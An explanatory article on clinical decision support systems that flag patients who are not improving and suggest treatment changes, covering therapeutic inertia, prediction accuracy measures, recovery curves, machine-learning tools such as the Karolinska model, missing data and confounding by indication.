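# Clinical decision support systems that recommend changes to treatment plans, and their oversight

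## What are these systems and what problem are they meant to solve?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Some systems flag patients who are not getting better in treatment and suggest what the clinician might change. These exist for psychotherapy, antidepressant treatment, high blood pressure and heart failure, among other things.

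An invented but ordinary case shows how these systems work. A family doctor prescribes an antidepressant to a woman who scores 17 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form scored from 0 to 27. Six weeks later she scores 16, which is still in the moderately severe range (15 to 19) and far from remission (below 5). In a clinic with such a system, five steps follow.

1. Measure. She answers the nine questions on her phone the evening before her visit.
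2. Detect. The software compares her 16 with the scores that similar patients had reached by week six, and marks her as "not on track", meaning that her progress is worse than expected at that point in treatment.
3. Propose. The doctor's screen shows a few options: a higher dose, a different drug, a course of psychotherapy.
4. Review. The doctor asks about the tablets and learns that they make her feel sick, and that she skips about half of them. The software had no record of this. A higher dose, which came first on the list, now looks like a bad idea.
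5. Act. The two of them settle on a different drug and a date for the next questionnaire, and the new score starts the loop again.

At the fourth step, the doctor decided not to follow the system's recommendation, which is called an override. A more hurried doctor might have raised the dose without asking. That would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough.

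The Trier Treatment Navigator, a German system for psychotherapy, works in much the same way. *Why do patients go off track* (Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes how patients answer eleven questions on a touch screen before every session. From the sixth session on, the software checks each score against a limit it calculates for that patient. When a score crosses the limit, the case turns orange on the therapist's screen and the therapist gets an email. The therapist can then open a set of questions and suggested interventions for whichever problem the patient's other questionnaires point to, such as low motivation or a recent setback outside therapy. The therapist still decides what to do.

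To recommend a change in treatment, a system needs a series of measurements, an expected rate of improvement, and a guess about how the same patient would do on a different treatment. That guess can't be checked directly, because no one can observe how the patient would have done on the treatment not chosen. The two better-known kinds of decision support work differently. A diagnostic program suggests what is wrong with the patient, and a later test or operation often shows whether it was right. A drug-interaction warning is close to a table lookup, in which the system checks whether a newly ordered drug and one already in the patient's record are listed as an interacting pair.

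One early system, a program for diagnosing abdominal pain, went into use at a Leeds hospital in 1971. Later that decade, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which chose antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules taken from experts. Similar rules still produce many of the reminders in electronic health records. In psychotherapy, Michael Lambert's group at Brigham Young University in 2001 introduced progress feedback, the routine reporting of patients' scores to their therapists. De Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, count more than sixty studies of it since. Later systems used machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past patients' records, so experts don't have to write the rules. Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2025), in *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial*, describe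 a model their group trained on data from more than 6,000 former patients of an internet therapy clinic in Stockholm. Most recently, developers have turned to large language models, which generate text and can take in clinicians' free-written notes, whereas older systems needed numbers and codes in fixed fields.

### Therapeutic inertia

All of this software addresses therapeutic inertia, the failure to change a treatment when the patient is not reaching its goal. Researchers have mostly measured it by reviewing prescriptions, and they report high rates.

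Abellán Alemán, Sánchez-Rubio Lezcano and colleagues followed high-risk patients in nine Spanish regions for about 90 days (*Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management*, 2026). Of 422 patients whose blood pressure was above target at the start, 208 (49%) had no change in their blood pressure drugs. For diabetes the figure was 31%. The team counted only patients who were taking their medicines, so missed tablets don't explain these figures. Doctors in the study were also told to step up treatment and see patients monthly, and the team accepts that ordinary practice may be worse.

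*Real-world assessment of treatment inertia in the management of patients* (LaVallee, Maughn and colleagues, 2023) used American insurance claims and health records from 2014 to 2018 to study 2,850 adults with depression who still had symptoms (a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more) after eight weeks on a stable antidepressant. Over the next sixteen weeks, 29% carried on with the same treatment, 54% had some change and 17% stopped treatment. Those who carried on unchanged had a median score of 16, nearly the same as the woman in the example. Seeing a psychiatrist made no significant difference. The study found that doctors should change prescriptions more often, but the drug company Janssen paid for it and Janssen employees helped to design it. On the other hand, the study counted even a lower dose as a change, which would reduce the share of patients recorded as unchanged.

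Probably less of this is a mistake than the raw percentages suggest. *When Doing Nothing Feels Safer* (De las Cuevas, 2026) reserves the term in psychiatry for cases where a reasonable and feasible alternative exists and nobody has a good enough reason for not reconsidering. A patient may have refused the alternative, the clinic may not offer it, or doctor and patient may have agreed to wait a month and look again. Prescription records show none of this. The paper also applies the term to failing to reduce or stop a drug that does nothing for the patient.

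The Spanish results are another reason not to use an unchanged prescription as a measure of poor treatment. Blood pressure fell by about the same amount whether or not patients' drugs changed. Some of that fall may have occurred because unusually high readings tend to be lower next time, and some of the doctors who waited may have been right to. But "bad" (LDL) cholesterol fell by 15.5 mg/dL less in patients with inertia in at least one condition. Patients weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and three months is short, so neither result settles much about harm.

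According to a Spanish expert panel in *Treatment-resistant depression and intranasal esketamine* (2025), the main reason clinicians wait to change treatment for depression is that they expect a patient who has improved a little to keep improving without a change. De las Cuevas adds that harm from a new drug is easy to trace to the prescriber, while another six months of low mood can't be traced to any one person's decision. Psychologists have studied this asymmetry extensively, but hardly at all in psychiatrists choosing treatments.

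### How well therapists foresee failure

A clinician who expects a patient to improve has no reason to change the treatment, but in psychotherapy that expectation is often wrong. Bjurner and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 60% of patients show no significant improvement after psychological treatment and that 5 to 10% get worse.

In the best-known test, reported in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict which clients would end therapy worse off than they began. According to de Jong and colleagues, the therapists named 3 of 550 clients, and 40 deteriorated. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy adds that the licensed professionals identified none of the clients who deteriorated and the trainees identified one.

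Those counts are enough to explain the terms that researchers use for any warning system, human or machine.

| Measure | What it means | The therapists' result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the patients who got worse, the share who had a warning | 1 of 40, or 2.5% |
| Specificity | Of the patients who did not get worse, the share who had no warning | 508 of 510, or 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the warnings, the share that were right | 1 of 3, or 33% |

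Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, was 92.5%, slightly below the 92.7% a therapist would have scored by never predicting failure. Accuracy is almost uninformative when the outcome being predicted is rare.

Hannan and colleagues also applied a set of formal rules to the clients' questionnaire scores, and by the third session the rules had flagged 85% of those who later deteriorated. This sensitivity has to be read alongside the specificity, because a program that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100%. Suppose the rules also flagged one in five of the clients who did fine. There would then be 34 correct warnings and 102 false ones, a positive predictive value of only 25% for a system that most people would call good. The comparison is also a little unfair to the therapists, because the rules used the same questionnaire that defined who had deteriorated.

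Therapists often seem to miss that a client has got worse, even though noticing this is easier than predicting it. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse*, studied a university counselling centre where clients filled in a symptom questionnaire before each session but no system alerted the therapists to a bad score. They examined 70 progress notes from sessions at which the client's score was clearly worse than at intake. Fifteen notes (21%) recorded a deterioration, 41 gave no indication of progress either way, and 2 recorded an improvement. In a further analysis of 41 sessions where the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the session before, about twice what counts as a reliable change, 32% of the notes mentioned it. Therapists may have noticed some deteriorations without writing them down, but if they noticed most of them, they left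 most of what they noticed out of their notes.

A much larger German dataset shows a similar pattern. *Out of sight, out of mind* (2022) compares clinicians' ratings with patients' own reports for 20,882 people who had hospital treatment for depression. Kaiser, who worked on the study, writes in *Feedback tools in psychotherapy* (2025) that when patients reported no meaningful change, clinicians agreed in only 7.8% of cases, and that they recognised 2% of the more than 1,000 patients who had deteriorated. But the 7.8% comes from a scale on which clinicians give an overall impression of improvement. Agreement was 57.7% on a scale that rates how well the patient is functioning, so how often clinicians miss a lack of improvement depends heavily on what they are asked to rate.

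Therapists also tend to rate their own work highly. In *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance*, Probst, Humer and colleagues (2022) asked 229 Austrian therapists to rate themselves from 0 to 100, with 50 as average. The mean rating was 79, and nobody chose a number below 50. On average, they estimated that 1.64% of their patients get worse. The survey did not check these answers against patient outcomes. Therapists who answer such surveys may be better than most, but it is unlikely that all of them are average or better.

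The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a Swedish trial of online therapy for adolescents who injure themselves. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, Pontén, Flygare and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians before treatment to predict which patients would have stopped injuring themselves a month after it ended, and had a machine learning model make the same prediction from the same information. The clinicians were right 63% of the time and the model 67%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Accuracy is a meaningful measure here because about half the patients stopped. But the model correctly identified 72% of the adolescents who went on injuring themselves, while the clinicians identified 52%. When asked whether each patient would improve at all, the clinicians said yes for 98%.

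Schilling and colleagues estimate that statistical methods generally have an advantage of about 13% over clinicians' predictions, which is useful but not enormous. The case for software depends less on this advantage than on how rarely clinicians predict failure at all.

### Measurement-based care and what counts as "not improving"

These systems depend on measurements. In measurement-based care, clinicians measure symptoms at regular intervals and use the results to guide treatment. *Transforming psychological practice with precision mental health* (2026) divides this into three activities: collecting the data, sharing it with the patient, and acting on it. A clinic can do all three on paper, but software makes collecting the data cheaper and adds warnings.

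*Digital mental health treatment implementation playbook* (2025) cites an estimate that fewer than 20% of American providers use measurement-based care. LaVallee and colleagues found a recorded PHQ-9 score for only 0.9% of about four million patients with depression and an antidepressant prescription. Their 29% figure therefore describes patients whose doctors were already measuring symptoms, and they suspect that other patients fare worse.

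Whether a patient counts as improving also depends on what the clinic measures. For depression this is usually a symptom score, and for diabetes it is glycated haemoglobin, a laboratory value that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Abellán Alemán and colleagues set the target below 7% for patients under 80 and below 8% for older ones, so the same result can miss the target at 79 and meet it at 80. Other clinics track daily function, such as whether someone is working or seeing friends. Pontén and colleagues tracked a target behaviour, self-injury over the past 30 days. A patient may sleep better and feel less hopeless but still not be back at work, and a system that uses only the symptom score will show that patient as on track.

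### How researchers test whether the systems help

A system can detect treatment failure accurately without helping patients, so the most important evidence comes from trials. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the system or to usual care, so that the two groups are, on average, alike in everything else. Bjurner and colleagues randomised 401 patients and also randomised the therapists. Half of the therapists used a tool that flagged patients at risk. The researchers told the other half that they were trying a new style of supervision, so that nobody would feel stuck in the control group.

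Randomising the therapists matters because a therapist who learns something from the software with one patient may use it on the next, who was supposed to get usual care. A cluster-randomised trial deals with this by randomising whole clinics or practices. But patients at the same clinic resemble each other, so a thousand patients in ten clinics provide much less information than a thousand patients randomised individually.

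Researchers often report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely patients' scores spread). If patients treated with the system end up one point lower on the PHQ-9 on average, and the standard deviation is five points, *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When *d* is 0.2, the average patient in the better group does better than about 58% of the other group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

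The type of outcome a trial measures also matters. Process outcomes are changes in what clinicians do, such as changing more prescriptions, while patient outcomes are changes in patients' health, such as fewer symptoms or deaths. Process outcomes are quicker and cheaper to collect, and a system that prompts doctors to change prescriptions will tend to score well on them. In the Spanish study, changed prescriptions (the process outcome) made no detectable difference to blood pressure (the patient outcome) over 90 days.

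## How does a system tell that a patient has stopped improving?

A system judges a patient's latest score by comparing it with a number fixed in advance, the scores of earlier patients, a forecast of how the treatment will end, or the patient's own behaviour before treatment began. The choice of comparison affects which patients get a warning, and how soon.

### Fixed rules

The simplest systems use a cut-off chosen in advance. A clinic might flag anyone whose blood pressure is still above target after three months, or whose depression score has not halved after eight weeks. According to Bjurner and colleagues, the platform that the Stockholm clinic uses for internet therapy has such cut-offs, and flags patients who have been inactive for more than seven days or who score 4 or more out of 6 on a question about suicidal thoughts.

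A rule like this needs no archive of past patients, and anyone can see why it went off. The hard part is choosing the number. Questionnaire scores go up and down from week to week even when the patient's condition doesn't, perhaps because someone slept badly or read a question differently. Many rules therefore ignore any change smaller than a threshold for reliable change, which measurement error alone would exceed only about one time in twenty:

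reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − r))

SD is the standard deviation of patients' scores, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, which is how closely the answers agree when the same people fill it in twice, with 1 for perfect agreement. *Bridging the feedback implementation gap*, by Ramsperger, Witthöft and Bräscher, used a 53-question symptom inventory scored from 0 to 4. Its standard deviation was 0.72 and its reliability 0.90, so a score had to move by 0.63 to count as a change.

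Their simplest rule flagged patients whose score had risen by at least that much since the start of therapy. Another used a rise of 50%. Both rules are meant for patients who get worse, and they miss those who stay the same. Neither would have flagged the woman whose depression score went from 17 to 16 in six weeks.

The team tested these rules on the records of 3,758 patients at a German university clinic, alongside two rules that compare each patient with earlier ones. The rules based on earlier patients did better overall, even though the study defined deterioration with the same reliable-change formula, which favored the fixed rules. Still, the team judged the 50% rule satisfactory, and a clinic with no archive of earlier patients' records could use it immediately.

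A system can also combine many cut-offs. *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure* (Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues, 2022) describes a spreadsheet that sorted patients in a nine-week online insomnia treatment into red (likely to fail) and green (likely to succeed). In week four the therapist entered the patient's questionnaire scores, and the spreadsheet compared them with cut-offs from older trials or, where no data existed, from the researchers' judgement. For most patients the result was unclear, and the therapist then added ratings on nine further factors, such as how well the patient was keeping to a restricted time in bed.

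Of the 66 patients whose treatment went on to fail, the spreadsheet marked 32 red, a sensitivity of 48%. Of the 133 whose treatment succeeded, it marked 115 green, a specificity of 86%. The average of these two percentages, called the balanced accuracy, is 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The therapists' ratings predicted little by themselves, but the therapists did know some things that the patients' questionnaires had missed. Adding their ratings to the questionnaires let a statistical model explain 56% of the variation in outcome, up from 47%.

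Forsell and colleagues propose 67% as the minimum accuracy for a useful system, because a randomised trial found that therapists who acted on these red flags prevented some failures. But the trial only shows that 67% was enough for one online treatment in which therapists could easily give a patient more time. A less accurate system might also have been enough, and changing a patient's drugs might require a more accurate one.

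### Expected recovery curves

People in therapy tend to improve quickly at first and more slowly later, so a score that is encouraging in week two can be worrying in week twenty. An expected recovery curve accounts for this by showing the course of scores predicted for a patient from similar earlier patients. Schilling and colleagues describe how the Trier Treatment Navigator uses such a curve.

1. The software searches the records of 1,234 former outpatients for those who most resemble the new patient, known as nearest neighbours. It uses only neighbours whose treatment went well.
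2. It fits a regression, a line of best fit, relating the neighbours' symptom scores to the logarithm of the session number. The regression also allows for how many sessions each neighbour had.
3. It calculates a 90% confidence interval around the predicted course. The upper limit is the failure boundary, and a patient who scores above it is not on track.
4. It updates the boundary at every session from the 6th to the 30th, taking into account how the patient has changed since intake.

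The curve is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of sessions brings the same expected improvement. The patient should improve as much between sessions 1 and 2 as between sessions 8 and 16. Lutz, Leach and colleagues borrowed the nearest-neighbour search from research on alpine avalanches and tried it on 203 British therapy clients in *Predicting change for individual psychotherapy clients based on their nearest neighbors*.

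The system counts a patient as back on track only if their score has dropped back below the boundary and has improved by a reliable amount since they first crossed it. Without the second condition, the warning for a patient close to the boundary could switch on and off every week.

The invented scores below show how this works. The scale runs from 0 to 3, and the patient scored 1.82 at intake. The boundary is 0.35 above the expected score, and a change must be at least 0.50 to count as reliable. For simplicity, the example uses the same curve throughout, although the real software would recalculate it.

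| Session | Expected score | Failure boundary | Patient's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.55 | On track |
| 8 | 1.18 | 1.53 | 1.64 | Not on track |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.46 | 1.45 | Still not on track: below the boundary, but only 0.19 better than at session 8 |
| 12 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.36 | Still not on track: 0.28 better |
| 14 | 1.01 | 1.36 | 1.09 | Back on track: 0.55 better |

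At session 8 this patient was doing slightly better than at intake, so a rule based on deterioration would not have triggered a warning. The curve did because similar patients who recovered had improved much more by then.

Since all the neighbours did well, "not on track" here means doing worse than successful patients, a stricter standard than doing worse than average. This should help catch failures early, but it will also flag some people who improve slowly and eventually recover.

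The method works best with a questionnaire at every session, but few clinics do this. Ramsperger and colleagues cite a survey in which only 5.2% of clinicians measured symptoms every one or two sessions. At their own clinic, patients filled in the inventory at sessions 10, 20 and 40 and at a few later ones, so no patient could get a warning before session 10. The nearest-neighbour rule still had the highest sensitivity of the four they tested.

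### The Karolinska tool

The tool that Bjurner and colleagues describe was built at the Karolinska Institute for 12-week internet therapy. Every night it predicts each patient's final symptom score. Treatment counts as a success if the score halves or falls below the cut-off for remission, and as a failure otherwise.

The predictions come from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions with a prediction at the end of each branch. The first question might be whether the patient's week-three score is above 20, and the next might be whether the patient has logged in since Monday. The computer builds each tree from a random sample of past patients, considering only a random selection of the inputs for each question, and then averages the trees' predictions.

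Weekly symptom scores have the most influence on the predictions. The other inputs include:

- age, sex and which of three treatments the patient is in (depression, panic disorder or social anxiety)
- how credible the patient found the treatment in week two
- the number of logins and the longest gap between them
- how much homework the patient has handed in, and how many characters it contained
- the number and length of messages in both directions
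- the day and hour at which the patient filled in each questionnaire, and how many milliseconds it took.

The model uses the length of messages and homework but not their content, so it treats a patient who writes "this is pointless" much the same as one who writes "this is working".

The therapist sees the prediction as one of four colours, each with instructions.

| Colour | Prediction | What the therapist has to do |
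|---|---|---|
| Green | Success | Spend about 10 minutes a week on the patient and keep replies short |
| Yellow | Too uncertain to say | Carry on as usual, at about 15 minutes a week |
| Light red | Failure, in the milder half of failed cases | Send a questionnaire about possible problems and suggest an adapted plan. If no problem turns up, the therapist may wait, but must adapt something if the patient is still light red one or two weeks later |
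| Dark red | Failure, in the more severe half | Telephone the patient as soon as possible for a structured interview, adapt the treatment and check the plan with a supervisor |

Therapists may override the colour. If a dark red patient is motivated and doing every exercise correctly, the therapist can leave the treatment unchanged after consulting the supervisor, but must record the decision and keep monitoring the patient. The instructions are not entirely consistent, because they also require some adaptation for every dark red patient, whatever the therapist thinks.

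A green rating from this tool matters as much as a red one, because the tool takes time away from patients it predicts will do well. A patient wrongly rated green gets less help than they would without the tool.

In *Methodological choices and clinical usefulness for machine learning predictions of outcome*, Hentati Isacsson, Ben Abdesslem and colleagues (2024) compare 1,680 models that they built on the records of 6,695 patients. The type of model they chose had a balanced accuracy of about 74% in development. The best model, a random forest, reached 80.7% in week four of treatment, but a simple linear regression that used only symptom scores, age and sex reached 77.8%.

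Even this small gap may overstate the random forest's advantage. Some patients had no final score, and the team filled in those scores with estimates that also came from a random forest. When they left out these patients and estimated only missing inputs, the best random forest fell to 76%, compared with 75.5% for a linear regression with the same inputs. The login times and milliseconds seem to add very little information beyond the symptom scores.

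### Machine reading of behaviour graphs

In behavioural therapy the outcome is often a count, such as how many times a child hits himself in a session. The therapist plots the counts from before treatment (phase A) and during it (phase B) on a graph and looks for a change. This compares the patient with their own baseline instead of with earlier patients. Behaviour analysts usually judge the change by eye, which they call visual inspection.

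A system can report improvement that hasn't happened (a false positive), which can leave a patient on a treatment that does nothing. It can also miss real improvement, which can lead the therapist to give up a treatment that works.

In the dual-criteria method, an older aid with a fixed rule, the therapist extends the average and the trend line of phase A into phase B and counts the points that fall beyond both lines. If phase B has five points, all five must fall beyond both lines to indicate a change. Lanovaz, Giannakakos and Destras (2020) tried to improve on this method in *Machine Learning to Analyze Single-Case Data*. They took 1,070 graphs from theses and dissertations, and an expert labelled each one as showing a clear change or not. A second expert agreed on 91% of them. The researchers reduced each graph to eight numbers, four for each phase (the average, the spread, and the trend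 line's starting level and slope), and trained four kinds of model to reproduce the labels.

An expert's label can be wrong, so the researchers also tested the models on 20,000 artificial graphs, half of which had a real effect built in. The fixed rule detected 88% of these effects, and the models trained on the full set of graphs detected 93 to 96%. All the methods had false positive rates of 5 to 6%. On another 20,000 graphs, many of them longer, the same models' false positive rate fell to about 2%, compared with 7% for the rule.

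Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021), in *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, then compared models with people. They gave 1,024 artificial graphs to five behaviour analysts with doctoral-level certification, and trained two new models on 96,000 others. The models were right on 77% and 81% of the 1,024 graphs, and the experts on 63 to 74%. Because 640 of the graphs contained a real change, someone who answered "change" every time would have scored 62.5%, about the same as the two lowest-scoring experts. Pairs of experts agreed, on average, on only 75% of graphs. The expert who detected the most real changes also saw a change in more than 40% of the graphs that had none, and the expert with the fewest false positives missed the most real changes.

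This test favoured the models, because the same program generated their training graphs and the test graphs. Some effects were also so small that random variation could hide them. The difference looks smaller on real data. Taylor and Lanovaz (2022), in *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods*, used 198 graphs from clinical data and found that raters agreed with each other on 84% of them and with a machine learning model on 85%. But nobody knows which of those treatments had worked, so agreement can't show whether the raters or the model were right.

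Patterns learned from some patients don't always apply to others. Kołodziejczyk and Limanowski (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting with Irregular Intervals in Applied Behavior Analysis*, used records from Polish therapy centres to forecast how many episodes of challenging behaviour a patient would have at the next session. When they pooled all the patients, for the typical patient none of their models beat a naive forecast. Ranges that should have contained the true count 90% of the time did so only 66 to 77% of the time. When they instead tested forecasts within individual patients' histories, the ranges contained the true count about 92% of the time, and the best model clearly beat the naive forecast.

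### How often a warning is right

A clinician who sees a red flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which balanced accuracy doesn't measure. For example, *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* (Philips, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which an algorithm predicted in week three of ten which patients would not respond to treatment. On patients from an earlier trial, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 68%, for a balanced accuracy of 74%.

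The new trial was meant to include 240 adolescents but enrolled only 35, mainly because Meta had stopped advertisers from targeting under-18s in the EU. The algorithm's results below are for the 31 participants with a final score.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not respond | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Responded | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 6 | 25 | 31 |

Five of the six flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 83%. But the algorithm missed six of the eleven adolescents who didn't respond, so its sensitivity was only 45%, while its specificity was 95%. Balanced accuracy was 70%, close to the earlier 74%, even though the algorithm had previously caught most failures and raised many false alarms. With so few patients, these figures are all rough. If one of the five correct flags had been wrong, the positive predictive value would have been 67%.

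Therapists who made the same prediction in week three identified 50% of the non-responders, with a specificity of 65%. The algorithm identified about the same share of non-responders in the new trial, with far fewer false alarms.

How often a warning is right also depends on how common failure is. For example, a system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 74% each might assess 1,000 patients.

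| | Half of patients fail | One in five fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 370 of 500 failures | 148 of 200 failures |
| False warnings | 130 of 500 successes | 208 of 800 successes |
| Share of warnings that are right | 74% | 42% |

The system is the same in both columns. When fewer treatments fail, there are more successful patients to flag by mistake and fewer failures to find. The Karolinska tool is used in a clinic where about half of treatments fail, and Bjurner and colleagues set it to show red and green equally often. In a clinic where one treatment in five fails, most of an equally accurate system's red flags would be wrong, and therapists might reasonably start to ignore them.

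### Missing questionnaires

All these methods depend on patients filling in forms, and patients who are doing badly may be the least likely to do so. This probably explains much of the algorithm's poor sensitivity in the adolescent trial. Of the six non-responders it missed, five had skipped at least one rating between the start of treatment and week three. When ratings are missing, its prediction moves towards the average course of earlier patients, most of whom improved, so an adolescent who stops answering appears to be getting better.

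Missing ratings were also more common than in the data behind the algorithm (23 of 140, or 16%, compared with 46 of 828, or 6%). In the earlier trial, therapist and patient usually discussed the latest scores in weekly text chats, which regularly reminded patients to fill in the form. The new trial dropped the chats, and Philips and colleagues suspect that this is why more ratings were missing.

Measuring less often doesn't solve the problem, because a clinic that measures only before and after therapy has a simple routine but a high risk of missing data (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023, *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy*). Leaving out patients with gaps in their data also works badly. When Hentati Isacsson and colleagues did this, they lost 55% of their data on average, and balanced accuracy in week four was 66%, compared with 71%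 when they filled the gaps with estimates.

A system can also use gaps in activity or records as information. The Karolinska model uses the number of days since the last login. Kołodziejczyk and Limanowski include the time between sessions among their inputs and keep a missing record separate from a count of zero. Otherwise, a session so chaotic that the therapist wrote nothing down would look like a perfect one.

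### Early warnings and accurate warnings

A warning is most useful early, when there is still time to change the treatment, but early predictions are less accurate. The best model from Hentati Isacsson and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 71.8% at screening, 72.6% just before treatment and 80.7% in week four. Collecting more data before treatment may not help much. *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* describes models that used pre-treatment clinical, social and genetic information on 1,790 patients. Given one patient who would improve and one who wouldn't, the best model would rate the first as more likely to improve about 75% of the time.

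The Karolinska tool rates every patient yellow for the first two weeks. The team estimates from past patients that 88% are still yellow in week three and none are by week seven, which leaves about half the programme for changes. Forsell and colleagues chose week four of nine for their insomnia patients because the hardest part of the treatment, spending less time in bed, should have begun by then. Therapists could see who was avoiding it and still had five weeks to help.

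Checking more often brings earlier warnings, but also more false ones. Suppose a patient who is doing well has a 5% chance at each session of scoring above the failure boundary by chance. If the 25 checks from session 6 to session 30 were independent, the chance of at least one false warning would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. The real figure should be well below that, because a patient's scores in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, but it will be higher than 5%. Lanovaz and Hranchuk warn that rerunning their models after every new point on the graph causes the same problem. Requiring two high scores in a row would prevent many of these false warnings, but it would also delay warnings by a week or more for patients who really are getting worse.

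How readily a system should issue a warning depends on what happens afterward. Ramsperger and colleagues gave more weight to sensitivity because they thought missing a treatment failure was worse than raising a false alarm. That seems right for internet therapy, where a false alarm leads to a questionnaire or phone call for the patient and takes some of the therapist's time. In antidepressant treatment, a false alarm could lead a doctor to replace a drug that was about to work with one that has new side effects, so the case for waiting for another score is stronger.

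## How does a system choose what to propose instead?

A warning that treatment is failing is a prognosis, a forecast of how the patient will do if nothing changes. To propose a different treatment, a system also needs to estimate the treatment effect, the difference the change would make to that patient. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* describes this gap in intensive care, where a model can predict that a patient is at risk of death without showing what would reduce the risk.

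Suppose two patients each have a 70% chance of still being depressed in three months on their current drug. On a different drug, the first patient's chance would fall to 40% and the second's would stay at 70%. An accurate warning system would flag both, but only the first would benefit from switching. A third patient, whose chance would fall from 30% to 10%, would also benefit but might never be flagged.

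### Confounding by indication

A treatment's effect can be estimated from old records by comparing patients who had it with patients who didn't, but this can make a useful treatment look harmful. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who tend to do worse whatever they get. This problem is called confounding by indication.

In the invented example below, 1,000 patients have not improved on an antidepressant, and their doctors add a second drug for half of them.

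| | Recovered with a second drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Milder depression | 70 of 100 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Severe depression | 120 of 400 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All patients | 190 of 500 (38%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |

The second drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups. Overall, though, the patients who took it recovered less often, because most of them were already severely depressed. Software that learned from the overall rates in the bottom row would advise against the drug.

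Comparing patients of similar severity solves the problem here, but only because the records include severity. A doctor who adds a drug because the patient looked miserable may never write that down. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset contains every such reason, and they recommend asking clinicians what is missing. Randomly assigning patients to treatments avoids the problem.

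### Clinical support tools

Psychotherapy systems mostly look for what might be keeping the patient from improving, rather than estimating treatment effects, and leave the choice of treatment to the therapist. Researchers use the term "clinical support tool" for the questions and suggestions that appear after a warning.

Many of these tools use the Assessment for Signal Clients, a 40-question form from Lambert's group that covers four areas. Low scores indicate problems. Schilling and colleagues used these cut-offs:

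| Area | Questions | Warning if the score is at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic alliance (the bond with the therapist and agreement on goals) | 11 | 39 |
| Motivation | 9 | 32 |
| Social support | 11 | 23 |
| Stressful life events | 9 | 23 |

A decision tree takes the therapist through the four areas in this order. It also prompts the therapist to reconsider the diagnosis, the need for medication and the method of treatment. In the Trier system, each area has its own page, which shows the patient's worst answers in red and lists questions for the therapist, such as what concerns the patient might have.

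The tree starts with the alliance, but among the 413 Trier patients a poor alliance did not predict going off track. Low motivation, stressful life events and a measure of risk (suicidal thoughts, drinking and drug use) did predict it. An earlier study that Schilling and colleagues cite also linked extreme setbacks to life events and lack of social support, and its researchers suggested moving these up the tree. But very few Trier patients reported a poor alliance, so the data provide little evidence about those who did.

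Many patients cross none of the form's cut-offs. In a study of 107 not-on-track patients at a hospital clinic, which Schilling and colleagues also cite, about 58% crossed at least one of the four. For the other 42% or so, the therapist learned that something was wrong but got no suggestion of what it was.

The Trier team added two areas, risk and emotion regulation (how well patients handle their feelings). With the longer list, 74% of the patients who went off track at some point had crossed at least one cut-off at session six, but so had 53% of those who stayed on track. Of the 249 patients who crossed a cut-off, 104 (42%) went off track, compared with 34% of all patients, so crossing a cut-off is a weak predictor of going off track.

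Emotion regulation produced the most warnings in both groups, probably because of how the team set the cut-offs. It has three scales, each with a cut-off one standard deviation below the average for earlier outpatients. About 41% of ordinary outpatients would get a warning if scores follow a bell curve, if the scales are independent, and if one low score is enough to trigger it. In the study, 45% of patients who went off track and 35% of the rest got one.

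Even a correct warning only identifies a problem the patient has, which may not be why the patient has stalled. If a patient has few friends but has stalled for some other reason, a therapist who works on the friendships may see no change in the depression.

### Guideline rules

Systems for medical treatment can often name a specific next step, because guidelines already list one. A simplified set of rules for high blood pressure might look like this:

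1. If blood pressure is above target on one drug, raise the dose or add a drug of a different type.
2. If it is above target on full doses of two drugs, add a third.
3. If it is above target on three, check that the patient is taking them, then consider a fourth, unless a blood test shows that the fourth would be unsafe.

The drugs in such rules have usually been through randomised trials, so confounding by indication is much less of a worry. But trials mainly report averages. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 9 points on average might lower it by 15 in one patient and 3 in another, and the rule proposes it for both. Trials have also compared only some of the possible next steps, so the rules rely on expert opinion for the rest. Some systems, such as AID-ME for antidepressants, therefore combine guideline steps with predictions for the individual patient.

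### Treatment-effect prediction

Treatment-effect prediction estimates how much better a patient would do on one treatment than on another:

predicted benefit of B = predicted outcome on B − predicted outcome on A

If a model predicts that a woman's depression score will fall by 6 points on a new drug and by 3 on her current one, the predicted benefit of switching is 3 points. This benefit is harder to predict than either outcome because it is usually smaller and combines the errors of both predictions.

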